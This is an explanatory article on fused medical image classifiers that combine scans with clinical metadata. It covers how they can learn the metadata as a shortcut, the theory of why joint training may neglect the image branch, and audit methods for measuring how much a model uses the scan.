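# Clinical metadata as a shortcut in medical image classifiers

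## How scans and clinical data are combined, and when reliance on the data is a shortcut

A medical image classifier is a program that takes a scan, such as an X-ray, a CT scan or a photograph of a skin lesion, and outputs a probability for each possible diagnosis. Developers train it on past scans with known diagnoses. Many classifiers also receive clinical metadata, the non-imaging data that accompany a scan, such as the patient's age, sex, symptoms and laboratory values, and which machine took the picture. A model that receives both is called a fused classifier.

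Fused classifiers often score better than models with one kind of input. Huang, Pareek and colleagues (2020), in *Fusion of medical imaging and electronic health records using deep learning*, reviewed 17 studies and found accuracy gains of 1.2% to 27.7%. But a better score does not show which input produced it. A model can lower its training error mostly by using the metadata, learn little from the scan, and then fail at a hospital that records the metadata differently. Relying on the metadata can also be medically justified. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how the model combines the two inputs.

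### From a scan and a table to one score

Most of these models process the scan with a convolutional neural network. The network slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across the image. At each position it multiplies the pixel values by the filter's numbers and adds up the results, which gives a large value wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern, such as an edge. The values from one filter form a map of where that pattern occurs. Later layers apply new filters to these maps, so they respond to larger and more complicated shapes. Training determines the patterns by adjusting the filters' numbers to reduce the model's errors.

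At the end, the network typically averages each remaining map into a single number. *Medical image classification by incorporating clinical variables and learned features* (Liu, Cai and Niranjan, 2025) applied one such network, ResNet18, to tuberculosis and skin disease. ResNet18's last layer produces 512 maps of 7 by 7 cells, so averaging leaves 512 numbers. These are the image features, the vector that the network computes from a scan just before classification. The individual numbers have no labels, but one might roughly track a white patch in the lung, and another the contrast typical of a particular scanner.

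The metadata need less processing. For a numerical field such as age, developers usually subtract the average and divide by the standard deviation. If the training patients average 50 years with a standard deviation of 20, an 80-year-old gets the value 1.5. Categories become one-hot codes, so a field with four possible values gets four slots, with a 1 in the slot that applies and 0 in the rest. *Reliability- and Anatomy-Consistency-Aware Multimodal Learning for Robust Fracture Classification from Bangladeshi Radiographs* (Farazi and Bithi, 2026), a study of 1,493 radiographs, replaced missing ages with the training median and added a flag to mark the gap. *Deep Multi-modal Fusion of Image and Non-image Data in Disease Diagnosis* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2022) found similar practices across the literature, including filling gaps with averages or with values from similar patients. Such a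 flag can itself carry information, because doctors order some tests only when a patient looks ill.

Concatenation then joins the image features and the metadata end to end into one vector. With 512 image features and six metadata values, the final classifier reads 518 numbers. In its simplest form it computes:

score = b + w_I·f(image) + w_M·m

Here f(image) is the vector of image features and m is the vector of metadata. The vectors w_I and w_M hold one learned weight for each entry, and the dot means multiplying each entry by its weight and adding up the products. The constant b is the score when every entry is zero. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into a probability. When there are several possible diagnoses, each has its own weights. *Enhanced Transfer Learning Through Medical Imaging and Patient Demographic Data Fusion* (Thomas, 2021) gives this version for skin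 lesions and heart recordings.

Suppose b is −3 and a scan contributes +1.5. If the metadata contribute +2, the score is 0.5 and the probability of disease is 62%. If they contribute −1, the same scan gets 8%. In this linear form the table adds the same amount whatever the scan shows. (Many designs, including Farazi and Bithi's, put further layers after the joined vector, and then a patient's age can change how much an image feature counts.)

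The image term, w_I·f(image), matters only if it varies between patients. If it is about the same for everyone, the classifier effectively isn't using the scan, even though 512 of its 518 inputs come from it. Liu and colleagues have the opposite concern, that hundreds of image features will outweigh a handful of clinical variables, so they compress the image features before joining the two. Both failures seem possible, and the number of inputs from each source doesn't determine which will occur, because a joint model can learn from the clinical table before it has learned much from the scan.

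### Joining features or averaging answers

Concatenation merges the inputs before the final classifier. The main alternative, late fusion, trains one model on scans and another on metadata, then combines their outputs. If the image model gives a probability of 30% and the metadata model gives 70%, a plain average is 50%. The image model has to learn from scans because they are its only input, although the combining rule can still give its output very little weight. Late fusion can't learn from the features of both inputs together, for instance that a given shadow means something different in a 20-year-old than in an 80-year-old.

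Developers also choose which parts of the system to train together. The image branch of the model processes only the scan, and the tabular branch processes only the metadata. Joint training adjusts the image branch's filters using the error of the final prediction. With frozen features, the filters stay fixed while the final classifier learns its weights. Huang and colleagues use "joint fusion" only for joint training and count concatenation of fixed features as "early fusion". Eleven of their 17 studies used early fusion and four used joint fusion.

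Thomas tried two kinds of fixed image features. One set came from networks trained only on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and the other from the same networks after further training on the medical images. In both cases the metadata was added after the image features were fixed, so it could not affect what the network extracted, and any over-reliance on it would have to be in the final weights. Joint training lets the filters adapt to the final task, but the metadata can then affect what they extract.

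### Two ways to score a classifier

AUC is the probability that a model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5. Suppose two diseased patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy patients score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The diseased patient scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

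Balanced accuracy is the share of each class that the model classifies correctly, averaged over the classes. If 90 patients are healthy and 10 are diseased, a model that labels everyone healthy has an ordinary accuracy of 90% but a balanced accuracy of (100% + 0%)/2 = 50%, which is what guessing would achieve.

With more classes the chance level falls. Farazi and Bithi sorted radiographs into four classes, and a model that knew only the patient's sex had a balanced accuracy of exactly 0.25. Their results also show why it helps to train models on one input alone:

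| Model | Balanced accuracy | AUC (averaged over classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata-only baseline | 0.498 | 0.744 |
| Image-only baseline | 0.574 | 0.833 |
| Fused classifier (concatenation) | 0.601 | 0.849 |

A model given only the patient's age, sex, bone type and side of the body, with no image, gets about halfway to perfect balanced accuracy, which the bottom row alone does not show.

### What the table contains

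Metadata can be sorted by source into patient traits and process variables. Patient traits, such as age, sex, fever and white blood cell count, describe the person's body and condition. Process variables, such as the scanner model, the hospital department and whether a doctor marked the order as a priority, describe the person's care. A priority flag can predict disease very well, but that is because a doctor already suspected something.

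Post-imaging fields are filled in after someone has read the scan, so they can contain the diagnosis. Farazi and Bithi measured how much each column in the Bangladeshi dataset reveals about the diagnosis, on a scale from 0 to 1. The "primary radiological observation" column scored 0.770, compared with 0.113 for bone type and 0.062 for age. They excluded that column, along with bone width and the size of the fracture gap, which are measured from the radiograph. Thomas likewise removed references to the diagnosis from the skin-lesion records. A model that relied on such a field would score very well in testing but be useless in practice, because the field is still empty when a prediction is needed.

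The same clinical entry can be a legitimate input in one model and a shortcut in another, depending on whether it exists when the model has to make its prediction. Cancer stage, which doctors assign partly from scans, would give away the answer in a model that detects tumours but is a legitimate input in one that predicts survival after diagnosis. *Design Choices for Multimodal Transformer Learning with Missing and Longitudinal Healthcare Data* (Mendes, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) uses it to predict survival in lung cancer.

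### Why context is often good evidence

Doctors read scans alongside clinical information, and there is no general reason why models shouldn't do the same. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a cloudy area on a chest X-ray suggests pneumonia in a patient with a fever and a raised white cell count, but in a patient with neither, a similar area may be a partly collapsed lung, fluid, or cancer. In one survey they cite, 87% of radiologists said that clinical information significantly affected their interpretation.

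Probability theory supports using clinical data alongside the scan. Suppose a finding is nine times as common in people with a disease as in people without it. If 1% of patients of a certain age have the disease, the finding raises the probability to about 8%. If 20% of an older group have it, the same finding raises the probability to about 69%. A model that gave both patients the same probability would be wrong. In the formula above, the metadata term can represent the starting probability, and the image term can represent the evidence from the finding.

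Most experiments with radiologists suggest that clinical information makes their readings more accurate. *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* (Castillo, Steffens and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 20 studies, 16 of which looked at accuracy. In one of these, by Song and colleagues, eight readers assessed 109 X-ray cases, and their mean area under the curve rose from 0.75 without the clinical history to 0.84 with it. Two of the studies found no change in accuracy. The evidence is of middling quality (the median study scored 4 out of 9 on the reviewers' checklist), but the overall benefit is fairly clear.

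The same review also shows that clinical context can mislead people, so the risk of relying too heavily on it predates neural networks. Babcook and colleagues gave radiologists ambiguous but normal chest X-rays of children, with a history that suggested bronchiolitis, a lung infection. The radiologists reported significantly more signs of disease than when the history did not suggest it. In another study, by Leslie and colleagues, the request form contained wrong information in five cases, and in three of them the report became less accurate after the radiologist read the form.

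### When reliance becomes a shortcut

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In their toy example, a network is trained to tell stars from moons using images in which every star is in the top right or bottom left and every moon is in one of the other two corners. Position and shape both separate the training images perfectly, so nothing in the data marks shape as the intended rule. The network learns to classify by position and ignores shape. It passes any test with the same layout, but its accuracy drops to chance when the objects are moved.

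A model uses clinical metadata as a shortcut when it relies on a link between a metadata field and the disease that holds in the training data but may not hold where the model is used. One test is whether the link could change at a new site. For example, staff at one hospital might mark an order as a priority when they suspect a fracture, while staff at another mark every order from the emergency department. A model that learned to rely on this mark at the first hospital would predict too many fractures at the second. The link between old age and hip fracture is biological and should hold much better across sites, though its strength will still vary between populations.

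A field may also be absent at the new site. If the software fills the gap with an average, that field contributes the same amount to every patient's score, and the ranking of patients depends on what the model learned from the other inputs, which may be very little. *UniMod* (2026) describes a glaucoma model that relies on phrases such as "suspected glaucoma" in the clinical notes, never learns the optic nerve changes visible in the photograph, and fails without informative notes. Wrong entries are harder to catch than missing ones, because a field containing another patient's data looks complete.

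Relying on the clinical data can hurt performance even at the original hospital, if the scan held useful information that the model failed to learn. A strong image-only baseline suggests this problem but doesn't prove it, because that baseline might be inferring the patient's age from the bones, and the clinical data already includes age. A better test compares the metadata-only baseline with the best fused classifier that anyone can train. If that classifier is clearly better, a fused model that only matches the metadata-only baseline is failing to use helpful information in the scan.

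Adding the scan to the metadata doesn't always improve the prediction. If the disease is independent of the scan once the metadata m are known, then P(disease | image, m) = P(disease | m), and the correct prediction doesn't depend on the scan. Some published results are consistent with this. In the review by Huang and colleagues, a model that predicted Alzheimer's disease from brain scans and cognitive tests scored 0.901 on the concordance index, a measure similar to AUC for predicting when events happen, compared with 0.896 for the cognitive data alone. Cui and colleagues list a survival model for 20 cancer types whose index stayed at 0.78 when tissue images were added to clinical and genetic data.

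Near-equal scores like these could mean that the scan adds no useful information to the clinical data, or that it does but the image branch was too weak to extract it. The first explanation is plausible for Alzheimer's, because cognitive tests measure the decline that the model is meant to predict. In general, though, one image model's failure to improve the score is weak evidence that no image model could.

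### Three claims that people run together

Critics of these systems often say that a model "isn't looking at the image". This can mean at least three things, each of which requires different evidence.

In the strongest form of the shortcut, the model ignores the scan. The term w_I·f(image) in the formula then barely varies between patients, so swapping one patient's scan for another's would leave the prediction almost unchanged. Farazi and Bithi's fused classifier can't be doing this, because its AUC is 0.849, compared with 0.744 for their metadata-only baseline.

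A model may instead use the scan but still depend on the metadata. Its image term varies and improves its predictions, but the model learned that term as a supplement to the metadata and performs badly without them. Poor performance without the metadata therefore doesn't show that the model was ignoring the scan. Showing that requires a test that changes the scan.

The remaining claim is that the model reads patient or hospital variables out of the pixels. This can happen even in a model that never receives a table. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, could identify the scanner model from a hip X-ray with an AUC of 1.00. Models can also pick up signs of treatment from the image. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, trained image-only models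 to detect a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest drain. The AUC was 0.85 when all the diseased test patients had a drain and 0.77 when none did. Such a model depends heavily on the image, so a test that swaps scans would miss the shortcut. Deleting the metadata columns wouldn't remove it, because the information is in f(image) itself.

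## Theory: why joint training can learn the table before the scan

When developers train the image branch and the tabular branch together, both learn from the same prediction error. If the metadata lower that error quickly, the image branch may learn late, or learn only what the metadata leave unexplained. Several research groups have worked out mathematically when this should happen. Most studied other pairs of inputs, such as video and sound, so their results may not apply directly to a scan and a table.

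### Ignoring the scan is always an option

In *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019) begin by arguing that the best fused classifier should do at least as well as the best model with one input, because a fused classifier can reproduce any single-input model by setting the final classifier's weights on the other input to zero. In the concatenation formula, setting the image weights w_I to zero leaves a metadata-only model, and setting the metadata weights w_M to zero leaves an image-only model.

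By the same argument, a model that ignores the scan is always among the solutions available to training. Such a model gives up only the accuracy the scan would have added on the training set, which may be small if the metadata predict the training labels well.

Wang and colleagues found that models combining several types of input often did worse than the best single-input model. They trained networks to recognise 400 human actions in Kinetics, a collection of about 260,000 videos. A network that saw only the video frames classified 72.6% of the validation videos correctly. Adding sound reduced accuracy to 71.4%, and adding both sound and a map of motion between frames reduced it to 70.0%. The network with frames and sound had a lower training error than the frames-only network but a higher validation error, so it was overfitting, meaning it had learned patterns that held only in the training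 videos.

They attribute this partly to the larger size of fused networks and partly to inputs overfitting at different rates. On Kinetics, the sound network overfitted most and the frames network least, so no single training schedule suited both. To measure overfitting, they compare a model at two points in training. G is the fall in its loss (a measure of prediction error) on held-out data, and O is the growth in the gap between held-out and training loss. The ratio O/G is small when the model is mostly learning things that generalise.

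Their remedy gives each branch its own classifier, alongside the fused one, and trains on a weighted sum of all the losses. If the overfitting of the different branches is uncorrelated, the weights that minimise the expected squared ratio are

weight of branch k = G_k / O_k², divided by a constant that makes the weights add up to 1.

With weights recalculated during training, accuracy on Kinetics with frames and sound rose to 75.8%.

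This weighting may not help the model learn from the scan. Suppose the tabular branch has G = 0.2 and O = 0.1, and the image branch has G = 0.3 and O = 0.3. Ignoring the fused classifier's own loss, G/O² is 20 for the table and 3.3 for the image, so the table gets 86% of the weight even though the image branch improved more. An image branch with millions of weights will usually overfit a small medical dataset faster than a branch with six input columns. The held-out data also come from the same source as the training data, so a metadata shortcut would count as learning that generalises.

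### One error signal for two branches

The two branches affect each other's training through the error they share. *Plug, Play, and Fortify* (2026) proves that, with a linear final classifier, this is the only way they interact. For a patient with label y (1 for diseased, 0 for healthy) and predicted probability p, the standard training rule changes the weights on the image features in proportion to

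(y − p)·f(image)

and the weights on the metadata in proportion to (y − p)·m. Suppose the patient has the disease. An untrained model gives p = 0.5, so the error is 0.5. If the metadata have already raised the score to 3, then p is 0.95 and the error is 0.05. This patient now changes the image weights only a tenth as much. The image branch ends up learning mainly from patients whom the metadata classify wrongly or leave in doubt.

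*Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) describes an extreme case of this in networks that combine text with images. The text has a clearer signal, so its branch quickly reduces the error towards zero. The image branch then receives almost no training, even if its features are still poor. The paper calls this a form of shortcut learning.

The image branch stops learning completely, though, only if the table removes nearly all the error. Many clinical tables can't do that. Farazi and Bithi's, for example, left plenty of error for an image branch to reduce. How much the scan contributes then depends on whether the remaining error is related to the scan and how long the image branch takes to respond to that error. Both can be calculated exactly in a simplified type of network.

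### The unimodal phase in linear networks

Zhang, Latham and Saxe (2024), in *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks*, studied networks whose layers only multiply and add. Take one metadata value M and one image value I, and pass each through two layers:

prediction = (a₁·a₂)·M + (b₁·b₂)·I

Here a₁ and b₁ are weights in the two branches, and a₂ and b₂ are weights in the final classifier. Fernando, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization*, write out the same example for concatenation. (Both groups call this "late fusion", even though the branches train jointly.)

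The prediction is a weighted sum of M and I, but the weights in successive layers multiply each other, which complicates training. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes b₁ at a rate of b₂ times the average of (error × I), and changes b₂ at a rate of b₁ times the same average. Both weights start near zero, so they barely change at first. As each grows, it speeds up the other's growth, so the product b₁·b₂ stays close to zero for a long time and then rises sharply. The metadata weights behave the same way but may rise at a different time.

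Suppose the metadata weights rise first and settle at the best values for a model that uses M alone. The image weights are still tiny, so they hardly change. The network is now near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero although a small step in the right direction would still lower the error. The network stays there for a while, and the error curve goes flat. This is the unimodal phase, in which a fused classifier has learned from one input but not yet from the other. A developer could easily mistake the flat curve for the end of training.

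Zhang and colleagues calculated how long the phase lasts. Shift all the variables so that their averages are zero. Let c_M be the average of y × M over the training set, c_I the average of y × I, and c_MI the average of M × I, and let v_M be the variance of M. If c_M and c_I are positive and c_M is larger, the network learns the metadata first, and

t_I / t_M = 1 + (c_M − c_I) / |c_I − c_M·c_MI / v_M|

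where t_M and t_I are the times at which the network learns each input. The numerator is the difference between how strongly the two inputs vary with the target. The denominator is how strongly the image varies with the error that remains once the metadata have been fitted. For inputs with many values, the averages become vectors and the formula uses their lengths.

### A worked example, and the effect of units

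Suppose the target is y = 1·M + 3·I, where M has variance 4, I has variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated. Then c_M is 1 × 4 = 4 and c_I is 3 × 1 = 3. The network learns the metadata first and takes 1 + (4 − 3)/3 = 1.33 times as long to learn the image.

However, the image is the more useful input because it accounts for 3² × 1 = 9 units of the variance in y, while the metadata account for 1² × 4 = 4. Zhang and colleagues use the term "superficial modality preference" to mean that the network starts with the input that is faster to learn, which may not be the one that reduces the error more.

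The order of learning depends on the units of measurement, because c_M and c_I are covariances, which grow with the scale of the input. The correlation coefficients, which don't depend on scale, are 0.55 for the metadata and 0.83 for the image. Rescaling M doesn't change the information it carries, but it can change which input the network learns first. Dividing M by its standard deviation of 2 gives it a variance of 1 and a weight of 2 in the target, so c_M falls to 2. The network then learns the image first, and the metadata take 1.5 times as long. Doubling M instead raises c_M to 8, and the image takes 2.67 times as long as the metadata.

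An age column left in years, with a standard deviation of 20, has 20 times the covariance with the label that the standardised column has. Standardising the table is therefore an easy precaution against learning it too early. It does not control the scale of the image features, though, which depends on the network's weights and changes during joint training.

### When the scan and the table overlap

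In the uncorrelated example, learning the metadata does not slow learning from the image. The remaining error is exactly 3·I, which is smaller than the original error but has the same covariance with the image, so the image weights receive the same gradient as they would in a network without metadata. With squared error, then, learning from one input slows learning from the other only if the two are correlated.

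Scans and clinical tables often contain some of the same information. For example, a patient's age is partly visible in the bones. In the table below, the target and variances stay the same and only the correlation between M and I changes.

| Correlation of M and I | c_M | c_I | t_I / t_M | Weight on M during the unimodal phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 4 | 2.33 | 1.75 |
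| 0.9 | 9.4 | 4.8 | 9.07 | 2.35 |

The true weight on M is 1 in every row. With a correlation of 0.5, the learned weight on M overshoots to 1.75 because it also accounts for part of what the image would explain. Zhang and colleagues call this misattribution. The network corrects it once it learns the image, but if training stops before then, the model will give the clinical field too much weight.

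If the two inputs are perfectly correlated, the denominator is zero and the network never learns to use the image. This does not hurt performance on the training data, where the image adds no information beyond the metadata. But the model could do much worse at a hospital that leaves the metadata field blank, because it never learned to read the same information from the scan.

### Temporary with ample data, sometimes permanent without it

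In these linear networks, the unimodal phase always ends if training continues, but the final model's quality depends on the amount of data. Zhang and colleagues simulated two inputs of 50 numbers each, so the network had 100 effective weights to learn. With 700 training examples, the error on new data closely followed the training error, and the final network did better than any network given only one of the inputs could.

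With 70 examples, the network overfitted the first input during the plateau. The training error stayed flat while the error on new data rose. Stopping when the error on new data is lowest therefore gives a model that has learned only the first input. Continuing until the network learns the second gives a model that has overfitted the first and can do worse than a single-input model.

A six-column table is hard to overfit with a thousand patients, so this exact sequence seems unlikely in most medical classifiers. In a more plausible variant, the model learns the metadata early without overfitting, and the image branch then starts by memorising individual scans. Validation error rises, so early stopping, which keeps the model with the lowest validation error, selects one from before the image branch learned anything useful. The linear theory doesn't cover this case, but the conditions for it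 (a small dataset, a large image branch and early stopping) are common in medical imaging.

### Where the branches join

Zhang and colleagues also varied the layer at which the inputs join. In networks that join them before the final layer, the layers after the join process both inputs. Learning from the first input enlarges the weights in these shared layers, which speeds up learning from the second. Joining later leaves fewer shared layers and lengthens the unimodal phase. Concatenation followed directly by a linear classifier has no shared layers, so designs with further layers after the joined vector, such as Farazi and Bithi's, should have a shorter unimodal phase.

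They tested this on networks that do have nonlinear layers. Each example was a pair of images of handwritten digits. Noise corrupted the first image in 60% of the pairs, the second in 20%, and neither in the other 20%. The networks learned sooner from the second image, which was corrupted less often. The table shows how many times longer they took to learn from the first.

| Layer at which the images join | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
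|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 1.53 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 3.38 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 6.38 | 2.53 |

The trend matches the theory, although in the convolutional networks the delay is small until the join is very late.

Joining earlier can stop a network from learning inputs that are predictive only in combination. In another test, the target was the sum of a plain number and a term that depended on whether two other values had the same sign, so neither of those two values predicted anything alone. Networks with separate branches always learned to combine them. Networks that mixed all the inputs in the first layer sometimes never did, particularly when the plain number varied a lot. Medical images are more like the pair of values than the plain number, because a shape is a combination of many pixels. The network may therefore need a separate image branch to learn the scan at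 all, even if that branch also delays the learning.

### How a small head start can become permanent

Linear networks eventually learn both inputs. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) proved in *Modality Competition* that a nonlinear network may never do so. In their model of the data, each class has a distinctive feature in each input. This feature is usually strong enough to identify the class, but in a small share of examples it is too weak. The network has one layer of neurons per input and adds the layers' outputs.

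A network trained on one input learns its features well, and almost all its test errors come from the examples with weak features. Joint training also reaches zero training error, but for each class the network learns the feature from only one input. The other input's feature stays near its random starting value until training has nearly finished.

Early in training, a neuron's match to a feature grows at a rate roughly proportional to its current value raised to a power of at least 2. If the power is exactly 2 and two features start with matches of 0.011 and 0.010, the second has only reached about 0.1 by the time the first reaches 1. A 10% head start has become a tenfold gap. Once the first feature is classifying the training examples correctly, little error is left to train the second.

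The head start depends partly on the strength of each feature and partly on the random starting weights. The joint network is more likely to learn the stronger feature, but there is always some chance that it learns the weaker one instead. Its test error is therefore approximately a weighted average of the errors of the two single-input networks. If those errors are 2% and 6%, and the joint network relies on the better input for 70% of the classes, its error is about 3.2%, which is worse than using the better input alone.

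Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a network that classified items from pictures and text. When they tested the jointly trained model's image encoder alone, its accuracy was zero for some classes, such as "fabric", that a network trained only on images could partly recognise.

The proof requires each input to be nearly sufficient by itself to predict the label. This fits a table that contains a field recorded after imaging, or one in which symptoms nearly determine some diagnoses. It fits a table of age and sex much less well, because those fields would leave many training errors that only the scan could reduce.

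### Measuring which input a network relies on

Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, propose that joint training is "greedy": the network comes to rely on whichever input it learns from fastest and then stops learning from the other. To test this, they defined a conditional utilisation rate. Their networks have two branches that exchange information at several layers, and each branch makes its own prediction. To cut off input B from the branch for input A, they replace B's contribution with its average over the training set. The utilisation rate of B given A is then

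u(B | A) = (accuracy with B − accuracy without B) / accuracy with B

where both accuracies are those of A's branch. If removing B lowers the accuracy from 80% to 30%, the rate is 50/80, or about 0.63. Wu and colleagues found this value for depth given colour in a network that recognises hand gestures from depth and colour video. The rate for colour given depth was 0.01, so the network was relying almost entirely on depth.

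A low rate for the scan doesn't prove that the network failed to learn something, because the scan may add no information beyond the metadata.

One of their experiments resembles a metadata shortcut. A network received two images of the same handwritten digit, one coloured and one grey. Colour was strongly linked to the digit in the training images but only weakly in the evaluation images. A network given only the grey images reached 99% accuracy, and one given only the coloured images reached 41%. The network given both reached 45%, little better than with colour alone, even though the grey images were enough to identify almost every digit.

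To separate the effect of the inputs from chance, Wu and colleagues also trained networks on two identical copies of one input. They repeated training many times with different random starting weights and learning rates. With identical copies, the difference between the two utilisation rates was spread evenly around zero. With two different inputs, the average difference was about 0.3 for the digits, 0.1 for front and rear views of 3D objects, and 0.4 for the gestures. Chance can make a single training run favour one input, but a consistent preference across runs has to come from the inputs themselves. Measuring how much a model uses the scan therefore requires training it several times.

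The experiment doesn't prove that learning speed causes the imbalance, because two different inputs also differ in how much information they carry. But a separate measure, based on how fast each part of the network changes during training, supports that explanation because it showed nearly the same pattern as the utilisation rates. Stronger L1 regularisation, a common way to limit overfitting by pushing weights towards zero, also made the imbalance worse.

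Relying mostly on one input doesn't always make a fused network worse than a single-input one. On the 3D objects and the gestures, ordinary joint training slightly outperformed the best single input. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) reports less favorable results from experiments with pairs of images, where the fused network beat the better single input only when the two were nearly equal in strength. Otherwise, the network underused the input it learned more slowly, which was usually the stronger one.

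That seems to conflict with *Plug, Play, and Fortify*, which concludes that the better-performing branch dominates training. The two agree if "better-performing" means performing better at that point in training. In the worked example above, the metadata branch performs better early on, although the image contributes more in the end.

### Noise in shared neurons

In *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse*, Chaudhuri, Dutta and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation that doesn't depend on which input the network learns faster. In the layers after the inputs join, one neuron may respond to features from several inputs. If a neuron carries a useful feature from the table and noise from the scan, reducing its weight to suppress the noise would also weaken the useful feature, so training leaves the noise in. The noise can then cancel out the scan's useful features, so that the scan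 contributes nothing. They argue that gradient descent favours this sharing because its updates tend to use only a few independent directions. If they are right, longer training won't solve the problem, because the network needs separate directions for the noise and the useful features.

In experiments on hospital records, they trained the encoder for the input that the fused model neglected, either through the fused model alone or also on the encoder's own prediction error. The second version reached a lower error, and the gap widened as the number of inputs grew. This fits their account, although the shared-error explanation would also predict a gap.

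For two inputs, their formula gives the minimum share of neurons that mix them as 2·d² / D², where d is the number of features from the smaller input and D is the total. Two branches with 512 features each give 0.5, while 512 image features and six metadata values give 2 × 36 / 518², or about 0.0003. The actual share could be higher, but the minimum is close to zero for an ordinary concatenation of a scan and a short table. Two of their main theorems also assume that every feature carries the same amount of unique information about the label, which is unlikely for a table containing both age and a tumour marker.

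### The opposite prediction

Some researchers expect the image to dominate. Pölsterl, Wolf and Wachinger (2021), in *Combining 3D Image and Tabular Data*, point out that summarising a brain scan takes a network several orders of magnitude larger than summarising a few clinical variables. They say that this imbalance encourages training to focus on the image parameters, so the fused model may be only marginally better than one that uses the image alone. They cite earlier work for the claim and don't derive it. Liu and colleagues have a similar worry.

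In the linear theory, the order of learning can depend on the number of input values, but not directly on the number of weights. If k image values all carry the same signal, the length of the covariance vector grows by a factor of √k. A hundred redundant values with a covariance of 0.3 each therefore have the same effect as a single value with a covariance of 3. A scan contains many redundant pixels, so its size could help the network learn from it sooner.

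A large image branch can also memorise the training scans. If it does this quickly, the shared error falls towards zero and leaves the metadata weights little to learn from. This would produce the outcome that Pölsterl and colleagues describe, but the model might have learned nothing about disease from the scans. The same mechanism can therefore favour either input, depending on which reduces the training error first.

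### A deep image branch and a shallow table

Most of the results above assume two branches of equal depth, but a typical medical classifier combines a deep image network with a table that has passed through at most two layers.

Zhang and colleagues extended their formula to branches of unequal depth. One example is a linear network with three layers for the table and six for the image, which join only at the output. If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally related to the target, and the weights in each layer start with a total size of 0.1, the image takes 250 times as long to learn as the table. Each extra layer multiplies the signal by another small number, which lengthens the slow start of training.

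That figure is not a reliable forecast for modern image networks. They use larger starting weights, normalisation layers and connections that skip layers, partly to avoid this kind of slowdown, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

The simplest design, which feeds metadata straight into the final classifier, also favours the table. The metadata weights don't depend on weights in an earlier layer, so they start to grow at once. In the worked example, the network learned the image first when the metadata was standardised. If M has only a single weight, standardising is no longer enough. The network is then halfway to learning M after about 0.7 units of time (one unit is the inverse of the learning rate), but it takes about 1.5 units to get halfway to learning the image, which still has two layers and starting weights of 0.01.

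Pretraining, by contrast, should shorten the delay in learning from the scan, provided that the pretrained features are related to the disease. The linear theory assumes that all weights start near zero, but many medical classifiers begin with an image network already trained on ImageNet. Its features vary between patients from the first step, so the final classifier can start using them immediately. If these features mostly reflect the scanner or the patient's build, the image branch still has to learn the relevant ones during joint training.

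With frozen image features, the unimodal phase largely disappears, because the error surface of a linear final classifier has a single valley with no saddle points. Given enough training, the classifier reaches the same predictions whichever input it learns first. If such a model still relies mostly on the table, then probably either training stopped early or the frozen features add little information about the disease beyond what the table provides.

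## Audits of trained models: how much of the prediction comes from the scan

The theory explains why a fused classifier might neglect its scan. Finding out whether a particular classifier does so takes an audit. Five checks are common:

| Check | What the auditor does | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata-only baseline | Trains a separate model without scans | How well the table predicts the diagnosis by itself |
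| Blank image | Gives the fused classifier a blank or average image with each patient's real table | How well the fused classifier does without a scan |
| Shuffled scans | Pairs each patient's table with another patient's scan | How much the predictions depend on having the right scan |
| Classifier weights | Compares the sizes of w_I and w_M | Very little, unless all inputs have the same scale |
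| Attribution map | Estimates how much each pixel or field affects a prediction | Which parts of the input the prediction is sensitive to |

A metadata-only baseline shows how much predictive information the dataset's metadata table contains. The other checks test one trained model, which may not have used all of that information.

### What the table predicts without a scan

Farazi and Bithi's Bangladeshi fracture study has an unusually detailed metadata-only baseline. They excluded the radiologist's observation, which largely revealed the diagnosis (normalised mutual information 0.770), and trained models on different subsets of the remaining fields.

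Their main score was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four classes. A class's F1 is the harmonic mean of recall (the share of true cases of that class that the model finds) and precision (the share of the model's predictions of that class that are right). For example, a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 0.4 give an F1 of 0.53.

| Fields | Macro-F1 without a scan |
|---|---|
| Sex | 0.139 |
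| Age and sex | 0.327 |
| Bone type | 0.440 |
| Age, sex, bone type and side of the body | 0.498 |

These scores come from gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. A small neural network with all four fields reached 0.483. Bone type is by far the most useful field, probably because some bones in the dataset had more fractures of a particular class than others. A model can use this pattern without detecting a fracture, and the pattern could be different at another hospital.

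The fused models did better than either input alone. Average macro-F1 over 15 training runs was 0.573 for scans alone, 0.587 for late fusion and 0.602 for concatenation. Residual fusion, in which the table adds a correction to the image branch's prediction, reached 0.603. The best model, at 0.605, also split the task into two steps, and it beat the image-only model in 13 of the 15 runs. The last three scores differ by much less than the variation between runs, so the choice among those three designs made little difference.

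These scores, like the AUCs, are too far above the metadata-only baseline for the fused models to have ignored the scans. In a smaller experiment with one run per test split, concatenation beat the image-only model by 0.045 with all four fields but by only 0.019 without bone type. More than half of the table's benefit therefore came from bone type.

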